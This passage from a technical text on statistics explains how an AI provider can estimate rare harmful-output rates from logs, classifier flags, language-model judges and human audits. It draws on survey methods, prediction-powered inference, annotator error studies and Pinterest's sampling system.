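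The postal list didn't show who had a licence, so respondents reported this in the questionnaire. The analysts became suspicious when some people sampled from the registry reported having no licence. They then tried to match every sampled address to the registry. Matching an address was fairly easy, but the survey had not collected names, so a person had to judge whether the angler who replied was the licence holder.

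In the household sample, about 4% of coastal anglers who said they had no licence actually had one, as did 6% of those elsewhere. But among anglers who said they had a licence, 46% in coastal counties and 63% elsewhere did not. Lin and colleagues suggest that people who had just told a government agency how often they fished were reluctant to admit fishing without a licence.

### How the wrong answers biased the estimate

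When θ is one half, an unlicensed angler in the household sample should get full weight and a licensed angler should get half weight. An unlicensed angler who claims to have a licence gets half weight, so only half of that person's trips are counted. A licensed angler who denies having a licence gets full weight, so that person's trips are counted one and a half times.

The bias of Hartley's estimator is therefore

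bias = (1 − θ) × (*D* − *L*),

where *D* is the number of trips by licensed anglers whom the survey recorded as unlicensed, and *L* the number by unlicensed anglers whom it recorded as licensed. Errors in the two directions partly cancel. In North Carolina *L* was much larger. The uncorrected estimate was 731,430 trips, against 942,360 when the analysts used the licence status from the matching. With θ = 0.5, the gap of 210,930 implies that *L* exceeded *D* by about 422,000 trips.

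The bias disappears at θ = 1, because the survey then uses only the household sample for residents and their licence status no longer matters. It is largest under screening, where the survey discards one sample's overlap cases to save money and so depends most on identifying them correctly.

### Two corrections with different assumptions

Lin and colleagues correct the weights without matching everyone. They check a random subsample against the registry and estimate *P*, the share of people giving a particular answer who are really unlicensed. Everyone in the household sample who gave that answer then gets the weight

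original weight × [*P* + θ(1 − *P*)].

For a non-coastal angler who claimed a licence, *P* is 0.63, and the correction raises the multiplier from 0.5 to about 0.82 (0.63 + 0.5 × 0.37). For a non-coastal angler who denied having a licence, it lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.97.

This correction assumes that, among people who gave the same answer, those with and without licences fish equally often. Lohr had proposed a different correction in *Alternative survey sample designs* (2011). Lin and colleagues say it depends on an unstated assumption that people with the same true licence status are alike, whatever they answered.

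The pilot could compare these assumptions because it had both the answers and the matches. The table gives the average number of trips over the two months, with standard errors in brackets.

| True status | Reported no licence | Reported a licence |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | 0.34 (0.14) | 0.88 (0.41) |
| Licence | 0.35 (0.46) | 0.98 (0.24) |

The averages differ little within each column and a lot within each row, so the number of trips varied with reported licence status, not true status. This favours the newer correction, but the standard errors are large. Among unlicensed anglers, those who claimed a licence and those who didn't differ by 0.54 trips, with a standard error of about 0.43 if the groups are independent. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The explanation that keen anglers hide their lack of a licence makes the pattern more believable than it would be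 from the numbers alone.

Lohr's assumption might be more plausible in a survey on another subject. Lin and colleagues give the example of a fishing survey that samples landline and cell phones. Whether people really have a landline may be related to how much they fish, because both depend on age. But among people with the same true landline status, mistaken answers about the landline are probably unrelated to how much they fish.

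### How many records to check

The corrected weights depend on an estimate of *P*, which adds uncertainty that standard survey software does not account for. Lin and colleagues used simulations to test how much this matters. They drew 400 units from one frame and 200 from the other, introduced three patterns of error in frame membership, and checked the true membership of between 5% and 20% of the units. They repeated each setting 10,000 times and counted how often the software's 95% interval contained the true total.

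| Units checked (first frame, second frame) | Simple random check | Stratified check |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 40 | 93–94% | 94–95% |
| 40, 20 | 91–94% | 93–94% |
| 20, 10 | 85–94% | 91–93% |

The ranges cover the three error patterns. When the simulation used the true error probabilities, the intervals contained the total 94% to 95% of the time, so the shortfall in coverage came from estimating those probabilities. In one pattern with the smallest simple random check, the true variance was 11.6 million, but the software's variance estimates averaged 6.3 million.

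A stratified check draws separately from each reported group, so no group has only one or two checked cases. Stratifying reduced the true variance in that pattern to 8.4 million with the same number of checks. The intervals were off by at most a few percentage points when the check included at least ten units from each reported group, so Lin and colleagues recommend stratifying the check. With smaller samples, they suggest the bootstrap or another method that includes the extra uncertainty.

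### What the correction did for the angler estimate

For the pilot, Lin and colleagues applied their correction three times, using the true licence status of 20%, 40% and 100% of the anglers in the household sample. They measured bias as the difference between each estimate and the one based on full matching. The standard errors below follow from their figures for bias and root mean squared error.

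| Estimate | Trips | Gap from full matching | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 731,430 | 210,930 | 124,000 | 244,531 |
| Corrected, 36 anglers checked | 889,860 | 52,500 | 174,000 | 181,809 |
| Corrected, 71 anglers checked | 863,488 | 78,872 | 162,000 | 180,311 |
| Corrected, all anglers checked | 905,947 | 36,413 | 173,000 | 176,954 |
| Full matching | 942,360 | 0 | 214,000 | 213,966 |

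Checking only 36 anglers removed three quarters of the gap. The correction also increased the standard error by about 40%, but the reduction in bias outweighed this. Checking 71 anglers gave a result further from the full-matching result than checking 36 did, probably by chance, since the table has only one subsample of each size. Even with every angler checked, a gap of about 36,000 trips remained. Lin and colleagues think the assumption of equal averages may not hold exactly.

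The corrected estimates have lower estimated root mean squared errors than full matching. They give similar weights to licensed and unlicensed anglers who claimed a licence, and more even weights usually reduce the variance. But this comparison assumes that full matching is unbiased, and so treats each estimate's measured difference from it as the true bias. The matching involved human judgement and may contain errors, and its standard error is as large as the bias it is used to measure. The pilot gives good evidence that the uncorrected estimate was too low, but only weak evidence about which of the other estimates was closest to the truth.

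### Misrecorded flags in the running example

The angler error rates don't apply to AI logs. They come from one state over two months, and only from households that had already reported fishing. The errors arose because people gave wrong answers about themselves, whereas a provider reads flags from a database. The formula for the bias still applies, with harmful outputs in place of fishing trips.

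Suppose the provider again audits 9,000 conversations from the log and 1,000 from the flag list, but misrecords 10% of the flagged conversations in the log sample as unflagged. The log sample's estimate of unflagged harms should average 1,000, but it now also includes a tenth of the 2,000 flagged harms, which the flag sample already covers. The screening estimator's total therefore averages 3,200 harms instead of 3,000, a bias of about 7%.

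The effect is large for such a small error because flagged conversations are about 100 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones. Lohr (2021) notes that the bias depends on the differences between domains as well as on the error rates. The misrecorded conversations make up 0.2% of those marked as unflagged but contain a sixth of the harms in that group. If the provider instead recorded a random 0.2% of the unflagged conversations as flagged, it would lose only two harms.

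An excess of 200 harms would be hard to detect in a single month, because the standard error is about 410. Averaging twelve months would reduce the standard error to about 120 but leave the bias at 200. Poststratification hardly changes the bias, because multiplying the harmful share of the supposedly unflagged audits by the correct total of 980,000 gives 1,198 harms instead of 1,200. A larger θ reduces the bias but makes the estimate rely more on the log sample's few flagged audits. The root mean squared error is 457 harms under screening and 434 at the best θ, which is now about 0.28.

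The number of flagged audits in the log sample is a poor check for lost flags, because it should be about 180, give or take 13, and a 10% loss would lower it only to 162. Comparing the whole log is much better, since 18,000 recorded flags instead of 20,000 would be obvious. The provider should compare conversation identifiers as well as totals, because errors in opposite directions can leave the total unchanged.

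### How a log can lose or gain flags

Such errors are most likely to arise when an engineer runs a new version of the classifier on the log sample, either because the log never stored the original flags or because the new version seems more accurate. Even a better classifier can make the estimate worse. Suppose the new version flags 1,900 of the 2,000 harms on the original list and 500 of the 1,000 that the old version missed. Its recall is 80%, up from 67%. Under screening, the 100 harms that it no longer flags count twice. The 500 that it newly flags don't count at all, because the provider discards them from the log sample and the flag sample could not have included them. The estimate averages 2,600 harms, 13% below the truth. If the new version caught every harm, the estimate would be at most 2,000, and the provider might conclude that harm had fallen by a third.

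Different time windows can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose the classifier runs three days behind, and the provider copies the flags into its log sample on the last night of a 30-day month. About a tenth of the flags will be missing from the copy. If the provider draws its flag sample a week later from the complete list, it will count harms in the late-flagged conversations twice. If it instead closes the flag list on the last night and fills in the log sample's flags a week later, it will drop late-flagged conversations from the log sample even though the flag sample could not include them, and the estimate will average about 2,800 harms. Using the same incomplete list for both samples would cause no bias, because conversations flagged too late would count as unflagged.

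Flags may also be attached to individual messages, while the log lists whole conversations. The angler survey had a similar mismatch between household addresses and individual licence holders. If a chat system gives a conversation a new identifier when a user resumes it, a flag may not match the conversation that contains it, and that conversation will count as unflagged in the log sample.

Message flags can bias the flag sample too, because a conversation with three flagged messages has three chances of selection. Suppose the 20,000 flagged conversations contain 24,000 flagged messages, of which 3,600 are in the 2,000 harmful conversations. About 15% of randomly sampled flagged messages would come from harmful conversations, although only 10% of flagged conversations are harmful. A provider that applied the 15% to all 20,000 conversations would estimate 3,000 harmful flagged conversations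 instead of 2,000. It can prevent this by reducing the list to one row per conversation before sampling, much as the angler survey deleted duplicate licence records. Alternatively, it could sample from the full list of messages and divide each audit's weight by the number of flagged messages in the conversation.

### Repairing the records

Lohr prefers designs that prevent mistakes about frame membership over later corrections, which need independent estimates of the error rates. A provider can prevent these mistakes by saving a copy of the flag list when it draws the flag sample and using that copy to mark which entries in the log sample were flagged.

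If the mistake has already happened, the provider needs to check the flag status of only the harmful conversations in its log audits, because harmless ones contribute nothing to Hartley's estimate. The 9,000 audits should contain about 27 harmful conversations, which the provider can look up in the list from which it drew the flag sample. This would remove the bias without any assumption about which flags went missing. If an outside service holds the list, the provider can send it the identifiers of those conversations.

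The choice of correction matters a great deal when nobody can look up individual conversations. In the example where a tenth of flags are missing at random, the correction that worked for anglers would do almost nothing. Only 0.2% of the conversations recorded as unflagged were really flagged, so the correction would reduce their weights by 0.2% and lower the estimate from 3,200 harms to about 3,198. It assumes that flagged and unflagged conversations are equally harmful if they are recorded the same way, but in this example the harm rate is 10% for flagged conversations and 0.1% for unflagged ones.

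Lohr's assumption fits this case, because conversations that lose their flags at random are as likely to be harmful as other flagged conversations. The provider can estimate that a tenth of the 2,000 flagged harms appear among the supposedly unflagged conversations and subtract 200. It could estimate the share of missing flags from aggregate counts, for example if the service reports 20,000 flags and the log shows only 18,000.

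After a re-run with a new classifier, neither assumption is safe. The old and new flags both carry information about harm, so conversations on which they disagree probably differ from those that both versions flagged and from those that neither did. The provider can measure part of the error by looking up the 100 or so harms that auditors found in the flag sample. If the log now lists ten of them as unflagged, the estimate counts about 200 harms twice, because each of the ten represents 20 conversations. The provider cannot use this check to count the harms that only the new version flagged, because none of them can be in the flag sample.

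Elkasabi, Heeringa and Lepkowski avoid the problem with a joint calibration estimator, which does not require data on frame membership. The calibration can still include membership, and they found that random errors in membership then have little effect on the estimates. Without accurate flags, a provider would need other variables that explain why its combined sample contains so many harms, and conversation length or language is unlikely to explain enough.

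## Simulations and tests of errors in automated and human labels

The estimate depends on accurate labels as well as accurate flag records, which put every audit in the right domain. So far, a person has supplied all the labels. To save money, a provider could use a language model as a judge to label all 20,000 flagged conversations and keep its human audits for the log sample. The judge's labels have no sampling error because they cover the whole flag frame, but any bias in them directly biases the estimated harm rate.

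### How much bias the cheap labels can have

Lohr's formula for how much bias a second source can have comes from comparing two mean squared errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the harm label among flagged conversations, *m* the number of flagged conversations in the log sample, and *b* the bias in the share of flagged conversations that the judge labels harmful. The human audits alone estimate that share with a mean squared error of σ²/*m*. If the audits get a weight of θ and the judge's labels get the rest, the mean squared error is

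θ²σ²/*m* + (1 − θ)²*b*².

With poststratification, the estimate of unflagged harms is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. The combination is therefore worse than the audits alone when

(*b*/σ)² > (1 + θ)/[(1 − θ)*m*].

With 9,000 log-frame audits, *m* is about 180 and σ is 0.3. At θ = 0, where the provider relies entirely on the judge for flagged conversations, the limit on *b* is 0.3/√180, or 2.2 percentage points. Since 10% of flagged conversations are really harmful, the judge can label up to about 12.2% of them harmful before the provider would do better to ignore it.

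A fairly good judge can exceed that limit. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate among flagged conversations, it would label 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of them harmful. Reducing the false positive rate to 3% would lower this to 11.7%, which is within the limit. Setting θ at 0.5 would raise the limit to 13.9%, but the provider would benefit less from an accurate judge. Auditing more of the log lowers the limit, because the audits alone become harder to improve on. With 36,000 log audits, the limit would be 1.1 points.

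A provider that knew the judge's bias could choose a θ that made the combination better than the audits alone. It can estimate the bias by comparing the judge's labels with the human labels on the same 180 conversations. For the judge with 13.5%, that estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the provider can barely distinguish an acceptable bias from an unacceptable one.

Lohr's condition follows Elliott and Haviland's (2008) *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, which examined adding volunteer web respondents to a random sample. They concluded that the volunteers help only if the bias remaining in their answers is at most 0.1 standard deviations, which is three percentage points for an outcome with 10% prevalence. They also concluded that estimating that bias adequately requires a random sample of 1,000 to 10,000 people. Three points is close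 to the limit for flagged conversations. For labels on the whole log, however, 0.1 standard deviations is 0.55 points, nearly twice the harm rate, so the rule is far too lenient there.

### A simulation with 900,000 businesses

Ang, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods to Produce Business Statistics Using Non-Probability Data*, tested how much such errors matter. They simulated 900,000 businesses resembling Australia's employers and a large dataset covering about half of them. The dataset resembles a flag frame on which every entry already has an automated label. They drew the large dataset and a random survey sample 2,000 times, with and without errors in the large dataset's values. To create the errors, they multiplied each business's earnings by a factor averaging 0.85 and then added larger errors for some businesses.

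The screening estimator used the large dataset's total without correction and sampled only the businesses missing from that dataset. This required a sample of about 4,560 businesses, compared with 7,715 for a conventional sample of the whole population. The table shows the root mean squared error for total weekly earnings as a percentage of the true total.

| Estimator | Accurate values | Values with errors |
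|---|---|---|
| Screening dual-frame | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Regression on known employment, conventional sample only | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Conventional sample calibrated to the large dataset's totals | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Large dataset reweighted to the population | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| The same, after modelling the errors | – | 3.2% |

With accurate values, screening beat the conventional sample despite using 41% fewer businesses. It also remained unbiased when a business's earnings affected its chance of being in the large dataset, which is consistent with the claim that an incomplete frame need not miss units at random. When the values contained errors, the screening estimate of the total was 8.2% too low. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because it would still have contained no businesses from the large dataset.

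The penalty was much smaller for overtime pay, which is harder to estimate from a sample. There, errors in the large dataset raised the screening estimator's error from 2.5% to 8.8%, compared with 6.3% for the regression estimator. Lohr's condition predicts this pattern, since a noisier sample makes a given bias more tolerable.

The third estimator in the table also uses the faulty values, but its bias was only 0.2%. It reweights the sampled businesses so that their faulty values add up to the large dataset's faulty total, then applies those weights to their correct values. The large dataset's values can be wrong as long as the sample contains the same wrong values alongside the correct ones. Modelling the errors also requires businesses with both faulty and correct values. It removed almost all the bias from the reweighted dataset, but its error was still four times that of the regression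 estimator.

Ang and colleagues recommend relying on the random sample when the large dataset contains measurement error, and suggest leaving some overlap between the two sources to correct the errors. An AI provider can keep this overlap by leaving flagged conversations in its log sample, which would add few audits.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

One way to use those overlapping labels is to measure the judge's error rates and solve for the harm rate. Rearranging the relation between the measured rate and the true one gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

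harm rate = (measured rate − false positive rate)/(recall − false positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this approach to language models, estimating the two error rates on a calibration set labelled by both people and the judge. If the raw flags in the example are used as labels, the measured rate is 2%, the false positive rate is 1.805% and recall is 66.7%. The corrected rate is (2% − 1.805%)/(66.7% − 1.805%) = 0.3%, which is the true rate.

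The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the provider overestimated that rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would estimate a harm rate of 0.15%, half the true value. At an assumed false positive rate of 2%, the estimate would be zero, and above that it would be negative. Overestimating recall by 10 percentage points would only lower the estimate to 0.26%.

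For small errors, a one-point mistake in the false positive rate matters (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as a one-point mistake in recall, where *p* is the harm rate. In the example, that is about 332 times, because the false positive rate applies to 997,000 harmless conversations and recall applies to 3,000 harmful ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same ratio for a different estimator and note that today's models usually have low failure rates.

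The correction is safer when applied only to flagged conversations, because harm is more common there, with nine harmless conversations for each harmful one. For the judge that labels 13.5% of flagged conversations harmful, overestimating the false positive rate by one percentage point would lower the estimated harmful share from 10% to 8.9%.

Correcting the harm rate with error rates estimated from a random sample of the log is inefficient. With 10,000 audits, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points for the false positive rate and 0.21 points for the corrected harm rate. Estimating the harm rate by counting the harms in the same audits has a standard error of 0.055 points. The correction uses the sample to estimate the classifier's error rates but does not use the sample's direct evidence about the harm rate.

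That evidence doesn't exist if the calibration set comes from elsewhere, such as a collection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction is then a natural choice, but it requires the provider to assume that the classifier's false positive rate on live traffic matches its rate on the calibration set to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Adding audited corrections to automated totals

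The difference estimator takes the average of the automated labels over the whole log and adds the average error found in the audits:

harm rate = average prediction + average of (human label − prediction) in the audited sample.

Machine-learning researchers call the difference estimator prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name introduced in 2023. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976. The estimator is unbiased no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as people audit a random sample and label it correctly.

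In the example, the flags average 2%. Among 10,000 random audits, the provider should find about 180 false alarms, which count as −1 each, and 10 missed harms, which count as +1 each. The average correction is −170/10,000, or −1.7 percentage points. Added to the flag average, it gives an estimate of 0.3%.

The standard error of the corrected estimate depends on how much the corrections vary. The harm label has a variance of 0.003, but the corrections have a variance of 0.0187 because there are so many false alarms. Using the raw flag as the prediction therefore raises the standard error from 0.055 to about 0.14 percentage points. The provider would need more than 62,000 audits to match the standard error it could get from 10,000 audits without flags.

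A tuned version multiplies the predictions by a coefficient chosen to minimize the variance. Machine-learning researchers call this version PPI++, and Mozer identifies it with the generalized regression estimator from survey statistics. The best coefficient for a yes-or-no flag is the harmful share of flagged conversations minus the harmful share of unflagged ones, here 10% − 0.1% = 9.9%, so each flag counts as about a tenth of a harmful conversation.

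With that coefficient, the estimator is poststratification. Suppose a share *w* of the audits are flagged, compared with *W* of the whole log, and *f* and *u* are the harmful shares of the flagged and unflagged audits. Then the tuned estimate is

*wf* + (1 − *w*)*u* + (*f* − *u*)(*W* − *w*) = *Wf* + (1 − *W*)*u*.

The right-hand side is the poststratified estimate, which has a standard error of 0.053 points with 10,000 random audits.

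*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which is consistent with the standard errors of 0.14 and 0.21 points here. It also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, an estimator that uses all the information in the labels is equivalent in large samples to the tuned version. A provider with binary flags and a random sample therefore has little to gain from a more elaborate formula. It can gain much more by auditing a larger share of the flagged conversations, which reduced the standard error here to 0.037 points.

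A better automated label would also help, mainly if it produced fewer false alarms. The next table assumes that a judge labels the whole log with 90% recall and that the provider uses the tuned estimator with 10,000 random audits.

| Judge's false positive rate | Share of its positives that are harmful | Standard error (points) | Random audits needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 13% | 0.051 | 11,300 |
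| 0.5% | 35% | 0.045 | 14,600 |
| 0.05% | 84% | 0.027 | 41,500 |

The same method can correct the labels of the biased judge from the start of the section. With 9,000 log audits and no judge, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of 0.056 points. Using the judge's uncorrected labels for the flagged conversations would raise the root mean squared error to 0.078 points. If the provider corrected those labels with the 180 audits of flagged conversations and a tuned coefficient, the standard error would fall to about 0.045 points.

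Mozer warns against using one pooled correction to compare two groups whose predictions have different average errors. Suppose an old and a new chatbot both have a harm rate of 0.3%, but the classifier flags 2.0% of the old one's conversations and 2.2% of the new one's, perhaps because the new one discusses risks more openly. The right corrections are −1.7 and −1.9 percentage points. A pooled correction of −1.8 would put the harm rates at 0.2% and 0.4%, so harm would appear to have doubled. Estimating a separate correction for each chatbot would remove this error, but more audits would not.

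### Constraining the judge's error rates

Shen and colleagues propose a method for cases where human labels are scarce. It estimates the harm rate, recall and false positive rate together by finding the values that make the observed labels most likely. It restricts each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the human-labelled sample, to keep a small sample from producing implausible rates. This adds some bias but reduces variance.

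Tests of the method used two collections that people had already labelled. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the task was to estimate how often a small language model misclassified comments, using a larger model as the judge. On SafeRLHF, the task was to estimate how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% on each, compared with tuned prediction-powered inference and similar methods. A 9% reduction is roughly what 10% more labels would give. A version that divided the data by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on SafeRLHF, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

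The method could easily make the estimate worse when harms are rare and the log is large. With 10,000 random audits, the 75% interval for the flags' false positive rate extends about 0.15 percentage points either side of the estimate, and the true rate falls outside it about one time in four. By Shen and colleagues' formula, fixing the rate 0.1 points too high would lower the estimated harm rate by about 0.13 points. They calculate this bias only for fixed error rates, and acknowledge that their theory does not cover intervals calculated from the same human labels as the estimate.

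### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A provider may want to check its results every day and stop auditing once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee when used this way, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that have at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check.

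Their method processes items as they arrive. Language-model judges score each item, and the method sets the item's chance of a human audit in proportion to the estimated standard deviation of its human label, as in the square-root rule for sampling by score. Every item has at least a minimum chance of being audited. The method weights the audits to account for these chances and uses the judges' scores to reduce the variance, so inaccurate judges widen the interval but don't make it invalid.

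Gao and colleagues tested the method on three collections, using three inexpensive judges. The table compares the average number of human labels that the method and its best competitor needed for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

| Quantity estimated | True value | Labels needed | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a language model and people's preferences in Chatbot Arena | 62% | about 870 | about 1,100 |
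| Average political leaning of news articles, from left (0) to right (100) | 52% | 483 | 566 |
| Share of news headlines containing misinformation | 55% | 616 | 742 |

In simulations, choosing audits by the judges' uncertainty worked about as well as choosing them at random, but choosing items on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse. Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to where human labels will most improve the estimate, although it might still help find classifier faults. The learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than random auditing to reach an interval six points wide.

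Allowing an audit to stop at any time makes the interval wider. In one simulation with a budget of about 2,000 labels, the final interval was 5.4 points wide, while an interval calculated only once at the end was 3.4 points wide. The wider interval would need roughly two and a half times as many labels to become as narrow as the other. A provider that publishes one figure a month from a fixed number of audits doesn't need the option to stop early, so it can use the narrower interval.

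None of these tests involved a rare outcome. In the experiments, the method audited at random until it had 30 labels and then began learning where to audit. With a harm rate of 0.3%, those 30 labels would contain no harms about nine times out of ten, so the method would have little to learn from. Gao and colleagues also assume that the human labels contain no errors.

### Annotators who miss rare events

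People are more likely to miss a positive case when positives are rare. Researchers have found this prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The participants looked for cancerous white blood cells, which made up 20% of the images to be labelled. A third of the images they saw were test cases with known answers, and the platform told them after each one whether they had been right.

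Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among the test cases. When the share was 20%, individual participants missed 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of healthy ones. When it was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

Combining nine people's yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of cancerous cells when 20% of the test cases were cancerous. Asking people for probabilities reduced the misses. Epping and colleagues then used the test cases to adjust each participant's probabilities, but the group averages of these adjusted probabilities were systematically too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Adjusting the group averages as well cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

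More votes can increase the miss rate. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which individual students missed an average of 51.1% of cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous. A majority vote of seven missed more. If each person independently recognizes a cancerous cell with probability *p*, a majority of three recognizes it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

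These error rates may not apply to trained auditors reading conversations. But harms are much rarer among unflagged conversations, at about one in 980, so the prevalence effect is a serious concern. If auditors missed 35% of all harms and raised no false alarms, the provider would estimate a harm rate of 0.195% instead of 0.3%. The bias would also distort comparisons between domains if one team audited flagged conversations, 10% of which are harmful, and another audited unflagged ones.

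### When auditors raise false alarms

False alarms by auditors have a larger effect than misses, for the same reason as in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose auditors recognize every harm but wrongly call 0.1% of harmless conversations harmful. Their false alarms among the 979,000 harmless unflagged conversations add 979 apparent harms to the 1,000 real ones, while those among flagged conversations add only 18. The estimated harm rate rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the classifier's apparent recall falls from 67% to about 50%.

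In a sample of 8,390 unflagged conversations, an auditor who was right about 99.9% of harmless conversations would raise about eight false alarms and find eight or nine real harms. About half of the auditor's positive findings would therefore be wrong, even though the auditor would seem extremely reliable in any ordinary accuracy test. At the 3% false alarm rate in the blood cell experiment, the full set of unflagged conversations would appear to contain more than 29,000 extra harms.

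This makes it risky to reduce misses by showing auditors more harmful test cases. Doing so might lower their miss rate among unflagged harms from 35% to 25%, which would recover 100 harms. But if it also raised their false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 979 false positives.

The provider can reduce that risk by asking auditors to report anything suspicious and then having a more careful panel review every reported conversation. If the auditors had 65% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, they would report about 14 of the 8,390 unflagged conversations and 106 of the 1,610 flagged ones, so the panel would read only about 120. The panel could remove many false alarms but could not recover harms that the first auditors missed.

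The statistical corrections above cannot recover those harms either, because they treat the auditor's label as correct. If the auditors and the judge miss the same harm, the difference estimator records no error. Shared misses are likely when developers train the judge on the auditors' labels. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the group labels that missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers missed 24% of cancerous cells in new images. Lohr warns that combining two sources can reinforce their biases when both err in the same direction.

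A provider can measure how often auditors miss harmful conversations by adding some that specialists have already judged harmful to the audit queue. If auditors recognize 130 of 200, their recall is 65%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. After removing the false alarms, the provider could divide its estimate by that recall, provided the planted conversations are as hard to recognize as the other harmful ones.

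## Measurements from deployed systems at Pinterest and OpenAI

Pinterest and OpenAI have both published how they measure rare violations in live traffic. Both sample items that no classifier flagged, so their estimates can include violations the classifiers missed. But language models supply nearly all the labels, and neither company has published how often those labels are wrong on ordinary traffic. When a harm is rare, labeling errors can affect the estimate more than the sampling does.

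### How Pinterest draws its daily sample

Dobi and colleagues measure Pinterest's harm rate as a share of views of platform content, not of AI outputs. Their system has run daily for more than a year and covers several policies.

Tens of millions of items may receive views in a day. Each gets a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + floor).

The chance that a draw selects an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If two items each have 1,000 views, one with a risk score of 0.8 has a weight of about 800, and one with a score of 0.02 has a weight of about 20. The first is 40 times as likely to enter the sample.

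To correct for this, the estimator weights each sampled item by its views divided by its chance of selection. That chance is proportional to views, so the views cancel and each draw's weight is proportional to 1/(risk score + floor). The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the violating draws divided by the total weight of all draws. A draw of the low-scored item counts 40 times as much as a draw of the high-scored one, which offsets its smaller chance of selection.

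Without the floor, items with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and the estimate would miss any violations among them. Items without a score yet get the day's median score, so new content can enter the sample too.

Dobi and colleagues use a floor of one millionth in their simulations. This keeps every item's chance of selection above zero but does little to limit the weights. An item with a score of zero would count 500,000 times as much as one with a score of 0.5, and if it violated the policy, it would dominate the day's estimate. A floor equal to the average score would be safer, because no item could then count more than twice as much as it would in a sample drawn entirely by views.

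The view counts in the formula have no real counterpart in a chat log. One label on a popular item may cover a million views, but a conversation usually has one reader, so an AI provider could use only the score and the floor.

Pinterest's method for breaking down the harm rate carries over more easily. For each sampled item, Pinterest stores how many views came from each country and each part of the app, so the same labels give a separate harm rate for each without a new sample. A provider could do this for languages or model versions, though the sample from a small group might contain too few harmful outputs for a useful estimate.

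### What the risk scores gain

Over a year of daily runs, the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. These ratios don't measure how much the scores improve the estimate. In the running example, sampling in proportion to perfect scores found far more harms than a simple random sample, but the estimate was no more precise. Dobi and colleagues do not publish production intervals with and without the scores.

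They compare intervals in a simulation of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which violate the policy. Harmless items score 0.2 on average and violating items 0.8. The simulation raises each score to a power before using it in the weight, so an exponent of 0 ignores the score and a higher exponent favours high-scored items more strongly. Each setting has 500 samples of 10,000 items.

| Exponent on the score | Violating share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to ignoring the score |
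|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| 2 | about 5% | about 0.46 |
| 4 | 20% | about 1.6 |

An exponent of 1 makes the interval about 46% narrower. With an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sample violates the policy, but the interval is 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1 and wider than with no scores.

Dobi and colleagues attribute this to a handful of extreme weights. In this simulation, most of those weights must belong to harmless items. The estimator divides by the total number of views, which it estimates from the sample. At an exponent of 4, an item with a score of 0.1 gets about 4,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.8, so one more or one fewer low-scoring item in the sample can change the estimated total greatly.

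However, Pinterest knows the true number of views from its logs, and Dobi and colleagues also give an estimator that divides by a known total. With that estimator and the simulation's score distributions, the interval at an exponent of 4 would be about half as wide as at an exponent of 1. An AI provider knows how many conversations it logged, so it should divide by that number too.

A high exponent would still be risky in practice, because real classifiers can give some harms very low scores, and a high exponent would then give those harms huge weights. The simulation mostly misses this risk, since only about one violating item in 6,000 would score below 0.2, the average for harmless items. Pinterest uses an exponent of 1 in production, and Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that brings in enough violating items.

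They also simulated score drift, in which a classifier gradually gets worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. Moderate drift widened the interval by 27% and severe drift by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. Even after severe drift, the interval was about 12% narrower than an interval computed without the classifier's scores.

The effective sample size barely changed as the scores got worse, because it depends on how uneven the weights are, not on how many violations the sample contains. The violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so the number of violations found is a better sign of worsening scores. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it estimates the harm rate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree. So far, the differences have been modest changes in the width of the interval.

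### How Pinterest checks its labels

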